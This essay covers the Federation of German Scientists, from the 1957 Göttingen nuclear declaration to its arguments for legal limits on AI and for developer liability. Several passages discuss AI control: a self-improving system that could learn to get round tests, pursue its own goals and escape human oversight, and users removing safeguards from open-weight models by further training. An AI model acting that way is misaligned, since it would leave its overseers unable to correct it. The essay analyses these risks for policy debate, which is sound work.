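# The Federation of German Scientists and scientists' responsibility for artificial intelligence

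## How nuclear weapons led German scientists to an ethic of responsibility

The Federation of German Scientists (Vereinigung Deutscher Wissenschaftler, VDW) is an interdisciplinary association of around 400 scholars who hold that scientists share responsibility for the consequences of their research. Physicists founded it on 1 October 1959. Nearly all of them had signed the Göttingen declaration two years earlier, which publicly opposed nuclear weapons for the West German army, the Bundeswehr. The founders included Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and the Nobel laureates Max Born, Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max von Laue. According to a VDW leaflet (2020), their guiding idea was that scientists must reflect on their work and inform people about its opportunities, risks and misuse. Scholars from the humanities and social sciences have since joined, and the federation now works on subjects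 including war and peace, climate change, biodiversity and digitisation. Since 2017, one of its study groups has worked on digital technology, including artificial intelligence.

The founders modeled the VDW on two American organizations, the Federation of American Scientists and the Society for Social Responsibility in Science, and the VDW traces its English name to them. They also wanted to contribute to the international Pugwash conferences, where scientists and officials have discussed weapons and security since 1957. The German Pugwash group is still based at the VDW. Götz Neuneck chairs both the VDW and the international Pugwash Council, according to the VDW's membership leaflet, *Weil Wissenschaft Verantwortung trägt* ("Because science bears responsibility").

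The preamble to the federation's statutes, VDW's *Satzung* (2023), lists its purposes. The federation aims to keep scientists aware of their responsibility for the effects of their work on nature and society, defend the freedom of research, work on the problems that science and technology create for humanity, and oppose every kind of misuse of scientific results. It also aims to get scientists heard in public, educate the public, counter plainly false information and strengthen international cooperation. Freedom of research and opposition to misuse can conflict, since the surest way to prevent a misuse is sometimes not to do the research, and the preamble does not rank them. No clause requires members to refuse a particular kind of work, though the federation has awarded a Whistleblower Prize to people who spoke out.

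Study groups, each on one topic, do most of the specialist work. A six-member board decides which groups to recognise, and the general meeting confirms the decision. Each group sends a delegate to a committee that assists the board. The groups publish their results in language lay readers can follow. At least two thirds of the members must be scientists who work, or worked for a long time, in research, development or teaching.

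### The declaration of April 1957

In the mid-1950s American troops in West Germany received tactical nuclear weapons, and the government in Bonn began to consider arming the Bundeswehr with them too. The physicists were close to the officials making the decision. Hahn was a deputy chairman of the German Atomic Commission, which Franz Josef Strauß chaired as minister for atomic affairs. Heisenberg and Otto Haxel were members, and Weizsäcker had lobbied for a place in its working group on nuclear physics, according to the anniversary article *Atomwaffen für die Bundeswehr?* (2007).

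Strauß then became defence minister, and the physicists tried to talk him out of the plan. They gave up on private persuasion when Chancellor Konrad Adenauer played down tactical nuclear weapons to the press on 5 April 1957, according to Universität Göttingen's *The "Göttingen Manifesto"*. Adenauer had likened the weapons to artillery. *Protest der Physiker* (Lorenz, 2011) treats this remark as the trigger for what followed, but not as its deeper cause. On 12 April, eighteen physicists and chemists published a statement written mainly by Weizsäcker.

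The Göttinger Achtzehn (1957), or "Göttingen Eighteen", began with facts that every expert knew but that the eighteen scientists thought the public did not yet know well enough. A tactical bomb or shell has about the effect of the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, and is small only compared with a hydrogen bomb. It can destroy a small town, while a hydrogen bomb can make an area the size of the Ruhr temporarily uninhabitable. The radioactivity from several hydrogen bombs could probably already wipe out the population of West Germany. The scientists knew of no natural limit to the development of such weapons and no technical means of protecting large populations from them.

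The scientists granted that mutual fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace, but they thought this safeguard was unreliable in the long run and would be deadly if it failed. They claimed no competence to advise the great powers, but they believed a small country such as West Germany would protect itself best by expressly and voluntarily renouncing the possession of nuclear weapons of any kind. They also pledged that none of them would take part in any way in making, testing or using such weapons. They closed by urging support for the peaceful use of atomic energy, to which they meant to go on contributing.

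The statement combines a public warning with a personal refusal. The warning, including the demand on the government, can succeed only by changing what other people believe and do. The refusal took effect at once, and the signatories needed nobody's agreement to keep it, but it could obstruct nuclear armament only if the state needed the people who refused. A West German bomb programme would have needed nuclear physicists, but the Bundeswehr eventually got American warheads on German launchers, an arrangement that did not need them.

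It was also unclear how far the refusal should extend, because nuclear physics is dual-use research, meaning that its results can serve both civilian and military, or both helpful and harmful, ends. The eighteen proposed to renounce the bomb while promoting reactors, and Heisenberg compared the gap between a reactor and a weapons plant to the gap between a penicillin factory and a poison gas works. In 1952, Haxel had said that every uranium power station is necessarily a factory for nuclear explosive, since it produces plutonium, and that no government in a crisis would leave that plutonium alone. Lorenz concludes that anyone who shared Haxel's view and seriously wanted to prevent the bomb should have given up reactors as well, a problem the signatories did not address.

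According to the introduction to Kollert (2000), a federation publication on West German nuclear policy, many scientists concluded from Hiroshima that even those in basic research must think about the possible military, political and economic uses of their findings, and tell others about them.

### Weizsäcker on knowledge, conscience and politics

In *Laudatio*, a speech in honour of his childhood friend Weizsäcker, Picht (1963) dated the concern with scientists' responsibility to an evening in February 1939. Weizsäcker came to Picht's flat in Berlin straight from a discussion among colleagues and told him that it might be possible to build a bomb big enough to destroy London. They spent the night discussing how to keep such a weapon from Hitler.

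In 1957 Weizsäcker published a lecture as a book, *Die Verantwortung der Wissenschaft im Atomzeitalter* ("The responsibility of science in the atomic age"), and the declaration he drafted that year made a short case for scientists' responsibility. The eighteen signatories cited their research, its application, and the many young people they had brought into the field. They also cited knowledge that the public lacked. Such knowledge can create a responsibility even for scientists who had no part in the research, since a physicist who never worked on fission may still understand warheads well enough to owe people a warning. But a physicist can know everything about blast and fallout without knowing what defence policy a small NATO member should follow.

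Weizsäcker gave the longer argument in 1963, in *Bedingungen des Friedens* ("Conditions of peace"), his speech on receiving the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade. It starts from the premise that knowledge creates power. Physicists studied the atom out of purely scientific interest and made nuclear weapons possible, and nobody can remove that knowledge from the world. He argued that, given humanity's political and social condition at the time, people would make use of such a possibility whether or not individuals refused to take part.

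He therefore held that individual conscience is not enough, even though he had signed a refusal six years before. He did not retract the refusal, but he gave it a different purpose. An open refusal can draw attention to the political and social conditions that create the danger and that people have to change. On this account, the refusal is a kind of warning, and its success depends on whether somebody with power responds.

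He thought foreign policy should gradually become "world domestic policy" (*Welt-Innenpolitik*), with governments settling their conflicts through institutions above the nation state. States should slowly give up the sovereign right to start wars, and he expected that an international authority would one day have to hold the monopoly on policing. He preferred institutions to goodwill because peace has to last for generations in every country, and people's intentions and feelings vary too much to secure that. He thought world peace might come through a last world war or take the form of an inescapable dictatorship, so it called for moral effort as well as planning.

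Part of that effort concerned technology in general. He thought it childish to do everything that is technically possible, and believed a mature user treats each device as a means to a human end. He said doctors had understood for millennia that their knowledge gave them power, and had bound themselves with the Hippocratic oath. He told young scientists that retreating into pure research was not acceptable, and that those who face the consequences of their work must first learn to reason about politics. He also defended colleagues who kept working within existing norms to build a lawful peace, and thought that both they and the refusers were doing something necessary.

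The premise most open to doubt is that people will use a weapon once it is possible, whatever individuals do. This looks sound for humanity as a whole but is less obvious for a single country, and the eighteen had addressed their demand to just one.

Weizsäcker worked between 1939 and 1942 in the "Uranium Club", the group of physicists behind Germany's wartime nuclear weapons programme, according to the Gifford Lectures biography *Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker*. He and his colleagues had much of their moral authority in 1957 because they had never built a bomb for Hitler, and some accounts present their declaration that year as a continuation of scruples they had already acted on under the Nazis. Lorenz rejects this. He writes that the physicists explored every direction until about 1941, and that they then did not pursue a large weapons project chiefly because they lacked the technical means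 and resources. If he is right, the signatories lose some of their moral authority, but their wartime work supports Weizsäcker's claim that conscience is an unreliable restraint.

### From warning to political action

An organisation's theory of change is the series of steps by which it expects its work to alter events. Judging from the declaration and the statutes, the federation's theory is that experts see a danger early, study it across disciplines and warn the public, and that politicians then act before the danger becomes irreversible. The events around 1957 are a fair test of the assumptions behind each step.

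Experts have to judge their own field impartially if they are to see a danger early, and the eighteen did this for warheads but not for reactors. Fritz Straßmann, who had discovered nuclear fission with Hahn, said in 1958 that reactors were not dangerous at all, and cited one in Stockholm that had so far harmed nobody. Lorenz suspects that the group deliberately kept quiet about civilian risks because its members wanted public trust and state money for reactor research. He thinks that for Heisenberg and several others, the declaration was public relations for a discipline whose reputation Hiroshima had damaged. His main example of a signatory moved by conscience is Born, who had retired and had no career left to protect.

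Other historians whom Lorenz discusses emphasize different motives. Elisabeth Kraus treats responsibility as the main motive, and Alexandra Rese adds that the scientists wanted to avoid being suspected of helping to arm Germany again. Mixed motives affect which dangers experts choose to report, although they do not make the facts about warheads any less true.

Study across disciplines assumes that people from different fields can reach a joint judgement while there is still time. The eighteen had skipped this step, since only physicists and chemists signed. Hans Jensen, a physicist in Heidelberg, declined to join them because he thought scientists understood far too little about politics to be effective. Lorenz goes further and accuses the eighteen of using their expertise to claim a say in a decision for which they had no democratic mandate. The federation's study groups are a reasonable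 answer to Jensen's objection. Lorenz's complaint is weaker against a body that publishes advice and leaves the decision to parliament, but it still applies, because experts who speak jointly put pressure on a government even if nobody elected them.

A public warning needs experts who are willing to speak together and an audience that listens, and the declaration had that audience. It dominated the front pages on 13 April, and within a week at least fifteen of the large West German dailies had commented on it, mostly with approval. The theologian and doctor Albert Schweitzer followed with a radio appeal at Easter, and in 1958 the campaign "Fight Atomic Death" spread across the country.

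Weizsäcker tried in 1958 and again in 1961 to unite the eighteen signatories behind a further statement, and Born wanted them to join the 1958 campaign as a group. All three attempts failed. Lorenz thinks this was mostly because the signatories feared being labelled "red". These failures may be the clearest argument for a permanent association, which does not have to reassemble the same eighteen people for every new danger.

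The warning could lead to timely action only if voters ranked it above their other fears and the government controlled the outcome, and neither condition held. Adenauer received Hahn, Weizsäcker and Walther Gerlach on 17 April. According to Universität Göttingen's anniversary poster *Die Verantwortung der Wissenschaft in der Gesellschaft* (2017), the result was an assurance that the government would continue not to produce nuclear weapons and would encourage other European countries to do the same. But West Germany had already promised not to produce them, and the eighteen had asked it to renounce possession. By Lorenz's account, Adenauer made a commitment on possession only for a few months in which no decision was due anyway.

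In September 1957 Adenauer's Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party won 50.2 per cent of the vote. The Social Democrats, who had taken up the physicists' demands, won 31.8 per cent; most voters feared the Soviet Union more than nuclear weapons. In March 1958 the new majority resolved to equip the Bundeswehr with "the most modern weapons", which cleared the way for nuclear arms. Secret talks with France and Italy about jointly producing a bomb continued until Charles de Gaulle stopped them that year. Kollert concludes that Adenauer and Strauß wanted West Germany to be able to produce the bomb, not just to have tactical weapons for the army. By 1963 the Bundeswehr had launchers for American warheads under a two-key system, in which both governments had to agree before anyone could fire.

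West Germany never acquired nuclear weapons of its own, and it later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Admirers give the eighteen some of the credit. The magazine Ossietzky (2017) describes how a broad peace movement grew with their support and the government's plan failed, but notes that nuclear sharing with the United States remained. Lorenz calls it a clear exaggeration to say that the declaration substantially helped keep Germany from becoming a nuclear power. The allies, above all Washington, would not give Bonn independent control of such weapons, and in his judgement the physicists influenced government policy for a few months at most. The order of events supports Lorenz's view, since Bonn kept seeking the weapons after April 1957 until its allies prevented it from going further.

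Lorenz does credit the eighteen with changing the debate. They exposed the official talk of artillery and small bombs as misleading, and they made public a question that Adenauer would rather have settled in private. Several parties wrote opposition to nuclear arms into their election programmes that summer. Lorenz also agrees with Arne Schirrmacher that the declaration was a concrete starting point for a new relationship between scientists and the public.

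The federation still treats the 1957 declaration as its precedent. In an appeal to politicians, the VDW (2024) repeated the sentence "Therefore we cannot remain silent on all political questions" and again objected to the reassuring distinction between tactical and strategic bombs. Its 2018 paper on artificial intelligence also invoked the declaration.

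## The federation's case for legal limits on AI, and the case for developers' own principles

In June 2018 the federation's study group on digital technology published its first statement on artificial intelligence. The group works on technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely social, legal and environmental effects before and during its introduction. *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018) responded to a set of 23 principles for AI research and use. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with existential dangers from technology, had issued them after a conference in California in January 2017. The paper called the principles an excellent starting point for discussion, but argued that they could not set or enforce absolute limits on AI and that states should do so by law.

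### Why the study group wanted limits in advance

Bartosch and colleagues begin with nuclear war, climate change and gene technology. States try to prevent any use of nuclear weapons, even tactical ones, because escalation could destroy everyone. Since they cannot trust one another, they rely on mutual checks and the threat of retaliation. States also agreed in Paris to limit global warming. The examples from gene technology are gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would, and amateurs who can make dangerous organisms in garage laboratories. In all these fields, people believe they control a process that is slipping away from them, and they have to act before it becomes irreversible. Bartosch and colleagues put AI in the same class and add that the public had barely noticed the danger.

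The comparison is better evidence that governments accept this reasoning than that they act on it. The paper concedes that economic and political interests often override climate science. Nuclear deterrence is also an odd model for limiting a technology, because it leaves the weapons in place and the Göttingen eighteen had called deterrence an unreliable safeguard in the long run.

The paper then argues that strong AI, meaning a system that can learn in general and develop itself further, will probably come. Weak AI, by contrast, learns only within one field of application. The paper cites the exponential growth of AI research and a survey of experts by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which gave median dates for strong AI of 2022 on an optimistic view, 2040 on a realistic one and 2075 on a pessimistic one. It also notes that large computers had already passed Ray Kurzweil's estimate of the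 brain's computing power, but this is weak evidence, because a fast computer can't learn without the right program. A footnote mentions that a German expert commission thought in 2018 that strong AI was not feasible in the foreseeable future. The paper's argument still holds if the dates are quite uncertain, because it needs only a real chance that strong AI will arrive before the rules are in place.

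They describe three ways in which such a system could endanger people:

- It could harm them as a side effect of pursuing a goal that people gave it. The authors adapt an example from Stephen Hawking, in which the careful planners of a dam resettle the residents and move the birds' nests, then drown 50,000 ant colonies that nobody had thought about.
- Somebody could build it to destroy, for instance as an autonomous weapon, and it could become effective enough to endanger many more people.
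- It could develop abilities that nobody intended and pursue goals of its own.

The paper argues that people would eventually be unable to correct such a mistake. A strong AI that rewrites its own program would learn faster than people do, even people working together, so from some unknown moment they could not follow its improvements, and control would become impossible. The paper therefore calls on governments to finish all the necessary steps well before anyone creates strong AI. Under its standard, strong AI must not endanger individuals or humanity in any form, at any time or under any circumstances.

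The step from "people cannot follow it" to "people cannot control it" is the weakest part of this argument. People control plenty of machines they do not follow, by testing them, restricting what they can reach and using other machines to check them. The best reply is that a system able to improve itself may also learn to get round the tests, and that people who use a second AI to check the first have to trust the second. Loss of control is therefore a serious possibility but not a certainty. That is enough to support the conclusion about timing, provided the loss would be irreversible and come without clear warning.

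### Jonas and the precautionary principle

The philosophical foundation comes from Hans Jonas, whose *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* ("The imperative of responsibility") appeared in 1979. Jonas proposed a "heuristics of fear", in which people deciding about a powerful technology should first imagine the harm it could do. He thought people see most clearly what they value when they imagine losing it. Where humanity's survival is at stake, he gave pessimistic forecasts priority over optimistic ones. His imperative was to act so that the effects of one's actions are compatible with the permanence of real human life on earth.

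Fear helps people find dangers, but it does not show how probable they are or what people should want instead. Bartosch and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show what people should want, and say that Jonas can tell people only how they do not want to live. An article in FIfF-Kommunikation (2018), the magazine of a German association of computer professionals, made the same point some months earlier. Its author wanted to combine the dystopian view with a utopian one, and asked who gets to define the utopia.

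The legal foundation of the federation's case is the precautionary principle, the rule that serious possible harm justifies protective action before anyone has proved the harm. The study group calls the EU's version its "legal compass". It reads the principle as a compelling call to take all targeted protective measures in advance, and cites Agenda 21, the action plan governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. The passage it cites makes a milder claim, that a lack of full scientific understanding is no excuse for postponing actions that are justified in their own right.

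The EU principle is also much less strict than the study group's version, which requires that there be no danger under any circumstances. In its 2000 communication on the principle, the European Commission required precautionary measures to be proportionate, to take account of the benefits and costs of both action and inaction, and to remain open to review as evidence improves. It accepted that regulators can rarely reduce a risk to zero.

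The communication does support the federation on two points. The Commission accepted that a total ban may sometimes be the only possible response. It also noted that European law already requires the makers of products such as medicines and pesticides to show that a product is safe before selling it. Extending that duty to AI would be a much smaller step than demanding absolute safety.

### What developers could offer

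The case for the Asilomar principles starts from the developers' knowledge. A rule about systems that improve themselves works only if somebody can recognise such a system, and in 2017 the people who could were mostly in the laboratories. Voluntary norms can also come quickly and, like the refusal of 1957, they take effect as soon as people commit to them. More than 1,000 scientists working on AI signed the principles within six weeks, while Bartosch and colleagues themselves expect enforceable international law to take decades. Researchers in California and Seoul can adopt the same norm without waiting for a treaty. Some 60 scientists from 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean institute working with an arms company, which the study group counts as an early effect of the principles.

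The signatories also addressed extreme danger. Under principle 19, people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do. Under principle 20, they should manage advanced AI with care that matches how profoundly it could change the history of life on earth. Principle 21 requires people to plan for and mitigate catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Principle 22 requires strict safety and control measures for systems that improve or copy themselves. Under principle 23, people should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for the benefit of all humanity.

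Bartosch and colleagues find most of this too vague or too permissive. Principle 1 contrasts "beneficial" intelligence with "undirected" intelligence, but they object that these are not opposites, since carefully directed intelligence can still do harm. They also ask who decides what counts as beneficial, noting that autonomous weapons are very useful to the companies that make them.

Under Principle 3, there should be a "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers. The federation replies that the two are not equals in a democracy, because parliament sets the objectives and the state punishes violations. This objection is a little unfair, because a minister can have a healthy exchange with researchers and still overrule them. But the principles contain no means of enforcement, so a company that broke them all would risk only its reputation.

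The federation objects that the signatories of principle 19 avoid drawing red lines by making no assumptions about technical limits. This confuses what AI could become able to do, which is the principle's subject, with what people should allow, which is the subject of red lines. Someone who refuses to assume that AI will stay weak has more reason to want red lines, and the federation relies on the same uncertainty when it argues that states must agree on limits beforehand.

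The study group's objection to principle 21 is stronger, because the principle requires efforts, which are not the same as success. It can still demand a great deal. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 80 million deaths, and the principle would require enormous efforts in proportion to that. Yet a developer could make those efforts, fail, and still have complied. The study group wants any non-negligible existential risk to trigger all the measures needed to avert it.

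The federation considers the wording of principle 22 appropriate to its subject, but objects that it lets work on strong AI continue under supervision and that the signatories never considered a general ban. On principle 23, the federation asks why anyone should want to allow a superintelligence, since even one that treated people well would leave them only the influence it chose to grant. It also doubts that "widely shared ethical ideals" could guide a superintelligence, because getting rich is a widely shared ideal and more than a billion people stand on each side of the dispute over abortion. This last objection may be the strongest, because it would apply even if developers solved every technical problem of control.

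### The argument from 90 per cent

More generally, the study group objects that the signatories assumed technology should develop without limits and needs regulation only in individual cases. It notes that the conference included a regulatory principle in its text only with 90 per cent agreement. The group argues that, under the precautionary principle, development should need 90 per cent approval instead.

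A demanding voting threshold gives most of the power to whoever benefits from the default. If 100 people vote and restrictions need 90 votes, a restriction with 85 supporters fails, and the other 15 people have kept development free. If development needs 90 votes instead and 85 people approve of it, the other 15 have stopped it. Assuming everyone who does not back the restriction approves of development, the two rules give opposite results whenever the restriction has between 11 and 89 supporters. With a simple majority of 51, they would differ only in a tie.

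That is a good reason to ask who chose the default, but it doesn't show which default is right. The conference vote is a flawed proxy for the burden of proof. The participants were choosing sentences for a joint statement, and organisers of such statements want near-unanimity because everyone's name goes under the result. Rejecting a sentence changed no law and gave nobody permission to build anything. A burden of proof also concerns evidence, and one good experiment can meet it even if a large majority disagrees.

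Who votes matters at least as much as the approval threshold. According to the paper, the people on the conference's programme committee had a direct or indirect professional interest in AI. If only AI developers voted, a rule requiring 90 per cent approval for development might not block any of it.

### Bans, lost benefits and states that defect

Bartosch and colleagues want governments to extend the precautionary principle explicitly to technical developments, make it legally binding, and require risk assessment and technology assessment. They call for national and international rules on both research and use, with sanctions and, where necessary, bans or moratoria. They say companies should put a system on the market only after adequate safety assessment, including extensive tests in realistic scenarios. They want technical experts to support regulators without having a decisive influence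 on the rules. They also discuss researchers' duties, disclosure, liability and autonomous weapons.

They do not call outright for a ban on strong AI, but their safety standard would amount to one if regulators took it literally. They acknowledge that advanced systems behave in ways nobody can reconstruct from their algorithms, and that some errors will remain inexplicable. Nobody could therefore prove such a system harmless under all conceivable circumstances. Their demand that developers irrevocably program ethical principles into every AI has a similar problem, because they also fear that a strong AI would override any rules people gave it.

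The usual objection to strict precaution, made by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that every option carries risks, so a rule against taking any serious risk forbids regulation as well as the activity it regulates. A ban on advanced AI could prevent the development of medicines that would have saved lives, and it could push the work towards secretive or careless developers. The study group partly accepts this in a footnote, where it asks regulators to consider the alternatives that people give up as well.

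Its best reply is that extinction is a different kind of loss, because humanity cannot recover from it. A delayed medicine can still arrive later, though too late for the patients who die in the meantime. Sunstein himself allowed for special precaution against catastrophes. This argument strongly supports a limited pause on the most dangerous work. It supports a permanent ban less well, because a ban would give up the benefits for good, and even less if advanced AI could help prevent other catastrophes.

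The risk that someone will break a ban is harder to answer. The federation's paper admits that even under an enforceable ban, somebody somewhere might build strong AI to gain power, and it cites Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. It adds that when one country gives up a technology, others sometimes take advantage, and gives nuclear power as an example. If ten states could each build strong AI and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking the ban, the chance that all ten would comply would be about 35 per cent.

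The authors respond that this cannot excuse gross negligence. That is a fair moral point, but it does not make a ban effective. They cite historical exceptions, including biological and chemical weapons and the coolants that damaged the ozone layer. But they concede that societies usually gave up such technologies only after the harm had occurred, which would be too late for strong AI.

Their writing on autonomous weapons suggests a better answer. They expect states to agree once each concludes that it could not safely control the weapons either. A government that believed the same of strong AI would have little reason to cheat. But the government most confident of its own control would be the most likely to break a ban, so a ban would also need inspection and outside pressure, like the allied pressure that kept West Germany from getting its own nuclear weapons. A country can keep some bans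 whatever its neighbours do, such as the general ban on AI in court proceedings that the study group leaned towards.

### The federation's later books and AI in late 2026

The federation returned to the argument in 2021 with a compendium by Schmiedchen, Kratzer and colleagues that grew partly out of its 2019 annual conference. *Wie wir leben wollen* ("How we want to live") covered liability, technical standards, work, health and education, so strong AI no longer dominated. An English edition, *The World We Want to Live in*, followed in 2022. The criticism of technological optimism stayed almost unchanged. Frank Schmiedchen, who had led the 2018 team, wrote in the introduction that public debate presumes broad consent to optimistic visions that remain vague, and that the few people who understand the technology can increasingly steer it without control. Hartmut Graßl, then the federation's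 chair, warned in his foreword that legislation was falling further behind technical progress.

Carsten Busch, president of the Berlin university that worked with the federation on the book, was calmer, writing in another foreword that most societies have repeatedly contained the dangers of new media and digital techniques over thousands of years. His examples were deception, defamation and addiction. Societies can recover from these, so his grounds for optimism do not apply to the irreversible case that worried the study group in 2018.

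The federation's next book appeared in 2025, with 32 contributors from research and business. According to the publisher's summary, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Wir* ("Artificial intelligence and us") holds that neither unreflective enthusiasm for technology nor excessive state regulation can determine what AI as a partner can and should be (Schmiedchen, von Gernler and colleagues, 2026). The tone differs from 2018, when the study group worried about too little regulation and compared AI to Pandora's box. But someone can oppose excessive regulation and still support compulsory testing and some bans, and a summary is weak evidence that the federation has changed its position. The volume has a chapter on the Asilomar principles from today's perspective and another on whether the EU's AI Act is a model of success or a paper tiger. In a chapter on trustworthy AI, *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche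 Intelligenz*, Schmid (2025) argues that systems must be trustworthy and that users must be able to judge whether they are. Regulators could test for that far more easily than for safety under all circumstances.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, meets part of the 2018 programme. It bans certain uses and requires companies to assess high-risk systems before selling them. It does not make developers prove a powerful model safe before they train it.

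The study group expected the transition from weak to strong AI to be continuous, and to happen where data, money and power were concentrated. This expectation has held up well. Anthropic, a leading AI company, estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude is much closer than anything that existed in 2018 to a system that improves itself beyond anyone's understanding, though it is not yet one. The doubts about voluntary commitments have also gained support. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and The Next Web reported that critics cited this decision in a November statement calling the company unsafe.

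That same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Much of this resembles what the federation asked for in 2018, though it comes from the kind of developer whose voluntary principles the study group thought inadequate. But Amodei opposes a general pause, and his plan would let training go ahead unless the government blocked it, whereas the federation wanted the developer to show first that it was safe. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would shape the rules to its own advantage. The study group had raised a similar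 worry when it asked that neither technical experts nor economic interests decide how states regulate AI.

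## What computer scientists owe, and who should enforce it

Legal limits on AI do not settle what the people who build it owe to everyone else. Individual researchers could take responsibility by foreseeing harm, warning others and, if necessary, refusing to take part, as the Göttingen Eighteen did. Universities and professional bodies could adopt codes of conduct and set up review committees. Parliaments could impose responsibility through liability and penalties. The federation's study group wants something from all of them but relies most on parliaments, because it doubts that employed researchers can risk following their consciences.

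### What researchers risk by speaking out

Bartosch and colleagues take their account of the individual's duty from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 specialists. Researchers should work out what their results could lead to, actively warn everyone concerned, and keep expanding the group of people who know enough to take part in decisions, and they cannot delegate this duty.

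Under Asilomar principles 4 and 5, researchers should also cooperate, trust one another, be open and avoid cutting corners on safety. The study group thinks this is realistic only between individuals. A few institutions, most of them public, pay people to work together in trust. Other employers reward openness only as far as it serves their own aims, such as profit or national security. A researcher whose openness conflicts with those aims may lose their job and status, or go to prison. In 2024, for example, reporters found that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms.

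This is a stronger objection to refusing than to warning. Suppose 100 engineers know of a danger, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of giving up a career over it. The chance that at least one speaks out is about 87 per cent, and one may be enough to inform the public. If they refuse to work instead, the project loses two people on average and carries on. In practice, the engineers' decisions are not independent, because they share an employer and the same reasons to keep quiet, so the chance of a warning is lower than 87 per cent.

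### Codes, committees and civil clauses

A profession can make speaking out easier by telling all its members that they have a duty to do so. The German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik) did this in its ethical guidelines, revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, members should stand up for human dignity even where laws or contracts do not require it or conflict with it. In justified exceptional cases, this can include telling the public about abuses. But the guidelines carry no penalties, and the society cannot reinstate members who lose their jobs for speaking out.

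FIfF, the computer professionals' forum for peace and social responsibility, is narrower and more demanding than the informatics society, which asks its members to judge each case. Computer scientists founded FIfF in 1984 out of alarm at the military uses of their field. It has already taken positions on the main cases, and it campaigns against cyberweapons and autonomous weapons.

The German Research Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research, and the Leopoldina, the national academy, issued joint recommendations on security-relevant research in 2014 and updated them in 2022. The recommendations concentrate on work whose results others could directly misuse to do serious harm. Under them, researchers should weigh the risks against the benefits, consider holding back some results, and in individual cases give up a project even if it is legal. University ethics committees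 advise researchers, but the decision stays with the researcher.

These recommendations suit a virologist who can foresee how an attacker could use an experiment's results better than they suit developers of general-purpose AI, who cannot list everything a model might do. The largest models also come from companies that no university committee oversees. Bartosch and colleagues accept this kind of self-regulation as a supplement to law. They want ethical commitments for both research and use, and design guidelines that several disciplines write together.

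A university with a civil clause goes further by committing itself to civilian research only. The University of Bremen adopted the first clause in 1986, and dozens of German universities have followed. A clause relieves researchers who do not want to work on weapons of the burden of refusing, but it also restricts colleagues who think it right to arm a democracy. More politicians have sided with those colleagues since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Bavaria banned civil clauses at its universities in 2024, and opponents including the education union GEW challenged the law in the state's constitutional court in 2025. The federal coalition that took office that year promised to remove obstacles to dual-use research and civil-military cooperation.

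Dual use limits what either policy can achieve. A clause can stop a contract with an arms company, but it cannot stop an army from using a published method for recognising images. A ban on clauses does not make individual professors want military work. The federation's statutes could support either side, since they commit it both to defending the freedom of research and to opposing the misuse of its results.

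### Liability for designers

Asilomar principle 9 calls the designers and builders of advanced AI "stakeholders" in the moral implications of its use and misuse. Bartosch and colleagues object that this seems to excuse people who build less advanced systems. A program they discuss elsewhere in their paper, which American courts used to predict reoffending, supports their objection. It was far from strong AI, yet early evaluations found a clear risk that it discriminated by skin colour. "Stakeholder" is also a weak word for someone who bears responsibility, because it also covers the victims.

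The study group prefers liability, which it considers decisive and practical, especially the rules on the burden of proof. It draws this view from the international negotiations on biodiversity and biosafety after 1992. Who pays for which damage affects decisions as early as the investment stage. The group expects resistance because rich and powerful companies generally fight liability claims, as they have after industrial accidents.

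The burden of proof can determine whether a company takes a precaution. A system might have a 1 per cent chance of causing 500 million euros of damage, which a safety measure costing 2 million would prevent. A company that would have to pay for all the damage faces an expected cost of 5 million, so it buys the measure. If victims could prove the cause in only one case in ten, the expected cost would fall to 500,000 euros, and the company would save money by not buying it. Proof is unusually hard with AI because even the developers cannot explain some errors.

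The EU has moved part of the way towards the study group's position. Its revised product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. But in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

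Liability works poorly for the danger that worried the study group most, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to sue it. This is a good reason for states to supervise AI through every phase of research, development and use, as the group also demanded.

### The disclosure dilemma

Courts and inspectors can establish fault only if they can find out how developers built a system. Bartosch and colleagues therefore want developers to deposit source code, design data, training data and training criteria with state-controlled institutions, to keep them publicly accessible in the long term. They acknowledge that disclosing algorithms makes misuse easier, and that reverse engineering, which is generally legal, already helps people develop AI outside any known structure. Nuclear physicists faced a similar dilemma, but someone who obtains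 a finished AI model needs only computers to use it, while someone who learned how a bomb worked still needed uranium and a factory.

Openly downloadable models allow a test of the proposal that was hardly possible in 2018. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, but most keep the training data private. The public therefore gets the part most useful for misuse but lacks much of what it would need to explain a fault. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

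Companies disagree about whether this openness is safe. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others backed a letter that promoted openness as the path to safety, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an opposing statement that warned that models could be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but also said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

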